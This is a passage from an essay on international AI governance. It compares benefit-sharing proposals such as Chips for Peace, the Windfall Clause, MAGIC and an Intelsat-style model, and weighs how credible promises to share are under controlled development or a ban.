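*Chips for Peace*, by former OpenAI employee O'Keefe, comes closest to the NPT. Its members would regulate frontier AI, share the benefits, and stop non-members from developing dangerous systems, partly by withholding chips. The United States and its democratic allies have a good deal of leverage because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. The proposal leaves open whether China could join. In Amodei's similar 2024 "entente" plan, as Carlsmith describes it, a coalition of democracies would use rewards and penalties to bring other countries into its system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how control over computing power could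 help enforce such arrangements.

The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that O'Keefe helped to write, applies to companies. They would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever earned. Signing would therefore cost a company almost nothing today, so now is the best time to get a legally binding promise.

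Other proposals would have states build advanced AI together. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. "CERN for AI" is a looser label for plans to pool researchers and computing power. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. CERN also publishes its results, which would be unwise for research on dangerous AI.

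Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, suggests a way to give other states a share without giving them control. Members invested according to their expected use of the satellites, and their votes depended on their investment. The American share was about 61 per cent at first. Other countries joined anyway because they wanted the service, and the American share shrank as their use grew. But the Soviet Union stayed out and later set up its own organisation.

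| Proposal | What states or people would receive | Who pays | What recipients do in return | Frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's options | Models, computing power or income | Companies, donors and richer states | Possibly follow safety rules | Continues |
| Chips for Peace | Models, technical help or cash | States that gain most from AI | Regulate AI and help to exclude non-members | Continues under safety standards |
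| Windfall Clause | Income | Companies with enormous profits | Nothing | Continues |
| MAGIC | Benefits from one joint project | Member states | Ban advanced AI development elsewhere | Continues only inside the project |
| CERN for AI | Computing power and research | Member states | Pay a contribution | Continues, usually alongside companies |
| Intelsat model | Part-ownership and votes | Members, according to their stake | Invest in the joint project | Continues under the leader's control |

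Governments have offered much less. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists shared benefits among its principles, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In 2024 the United States announced a $100 million partnership for developing countries, about a tenth of what Dennis and colleagues think a single training run might cost by 2027. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an opinion piece, celebrates Israel and Qatar joining the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Their decisions suggest that countries want American technology, but not that they would give up anything important for it. None of these offers guarantees other states a share of the income from superintelligence.

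### Whether a promise to share would hold

A state that won the race to superintelligence could refuse to share the benefits, and its rivals know in advance that no court could force it to share them. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, guaranteeing the loser half the value of winning lowers the threshold for a mutual halt from 1.6 to 0.3. If the loser sees a one in five chance that the winner will keep a promise to share, the threshold falls only to 1.3. Most of the effect therefore depends on whether other states believe the promise.

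They have reason to doubt it. Many rich countries have missed the UN aid target for decades, and OpenAI has abandoned a promise much like the Windfall Clause. The company had capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. The cap made it harder to raise money, and OpenAI removed it in a restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit received a stake of about 26 per cent, which may still make it very rich, but it no longer has a claim to everything above the cap.

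The best reply is to start sharing the benefits before anyone wins the race. States could receive shares in AI companies now, or payments that begin when an agreement takes effect and grow with the industry. The promise would then be harder to break, because the leading state would have to take back something that others already owned. It could still do so, since a government can seize shares in a company on its own territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that very advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but states would need the assurance before such a system existed.

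Recipients can also break their promises, and O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging any agreement by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. Published weights and unrestricted chips do badly by this measure because a state could keep using them after it left. A provider can end access to a model on its own servers, so sharing access this way does well, but the recipient has to trust a foreign provider.

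Sharing technology without conditions can also draw a weaker state into the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100, racing costs 15, and a lagging state has a 10 per cent chance of winning. It expects to lose 5 by racing, so it stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 30 per cent, it expects to gain 15 and joins. To keep it out, the leader would then have to offer it more than 15 on condition that it did not race. Income paid on that condition therefore reduces the danger.

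States left out of an agreement have no share of its benefits to lose. *Chips for Peace* relies on denying them chips, but China is building its own chip industry in response to existing export controls. If it succeeds, exclusion will be much less effective and may have made China more determined to compete. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, offering to include China early could be much easier than trying to stop it later. Barnett and Scher suggest that sharing benefits might even help states move from threatening to sabotage each other's projects towards a verified agreement.

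A joint project would have no competitors to overtake it or limit its power. Whoever controlled it could decide which countries received medicines, computing power or military help. Dennis and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern about all benefit sharing, that powerful states could threaten to withdraw the benefits to get their way on other matters. Supporters of a joint project can answer that a private company or a single government might otherwise hold the same power with no obligation to anyone. Voting rules and guaranteed shares would help only if the members could enforce them against the country hosting the computers. O'Keefe doubts that states would trust an international body even to regulate their AI companies directly, and a joint project would require much more trust.

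### Sharing under a ban

States would need to share the benefits of AI under a ban as well as under controlled development, although there is more to share if development continues. A poor country that agreed not to train frontier models would give up a chance to catch up, and cheap access to existing models could compensate it for some of that loss. MIRI's draft treaty permits uses that leave room for such access. Carlsmith thinks states are more likely to adopt restraint if it allows harmless applications.

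Compensation under a ban would be smaller than under controlled development because there would be no gains from superintelligence to share. States could still agree in advance how to divide those gains if the ban ended. Each would then have less reason to fear that a rival would take everything once development resumed, and less reason to prepare in secret to resume it. How much each state could demand would depend partly on its position in AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives when they sign may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and its closest rival. It adds that if states expect large benefits from AI, it matters more that the conditions for relaxing the limits accurately identify when doing so is safe.

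MAGIC would combine a ban with sharing by prohibiting advanced AI everywhere except in one joint project. This would remove the pressure to cut corners, but the project's researchers would still have to show that they could control what they built. Suppose a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and haste accounts for 5 percentage points of it. A joint project that avoided the haste but solved none of the technical problems would still carry a 10 per cent risk, which is above the 9.1 per cent threshold for a ban if a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a needless ban. With no rival close behind, the project could wait for better evidence, although its members might disagree about how long.

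Sharing the benefits fairly would also partly answer the earlier objection that a launch endangers even people who gain nothing from it. It would not make the system safer, and people who receive a share could still refuse to accept the risk.
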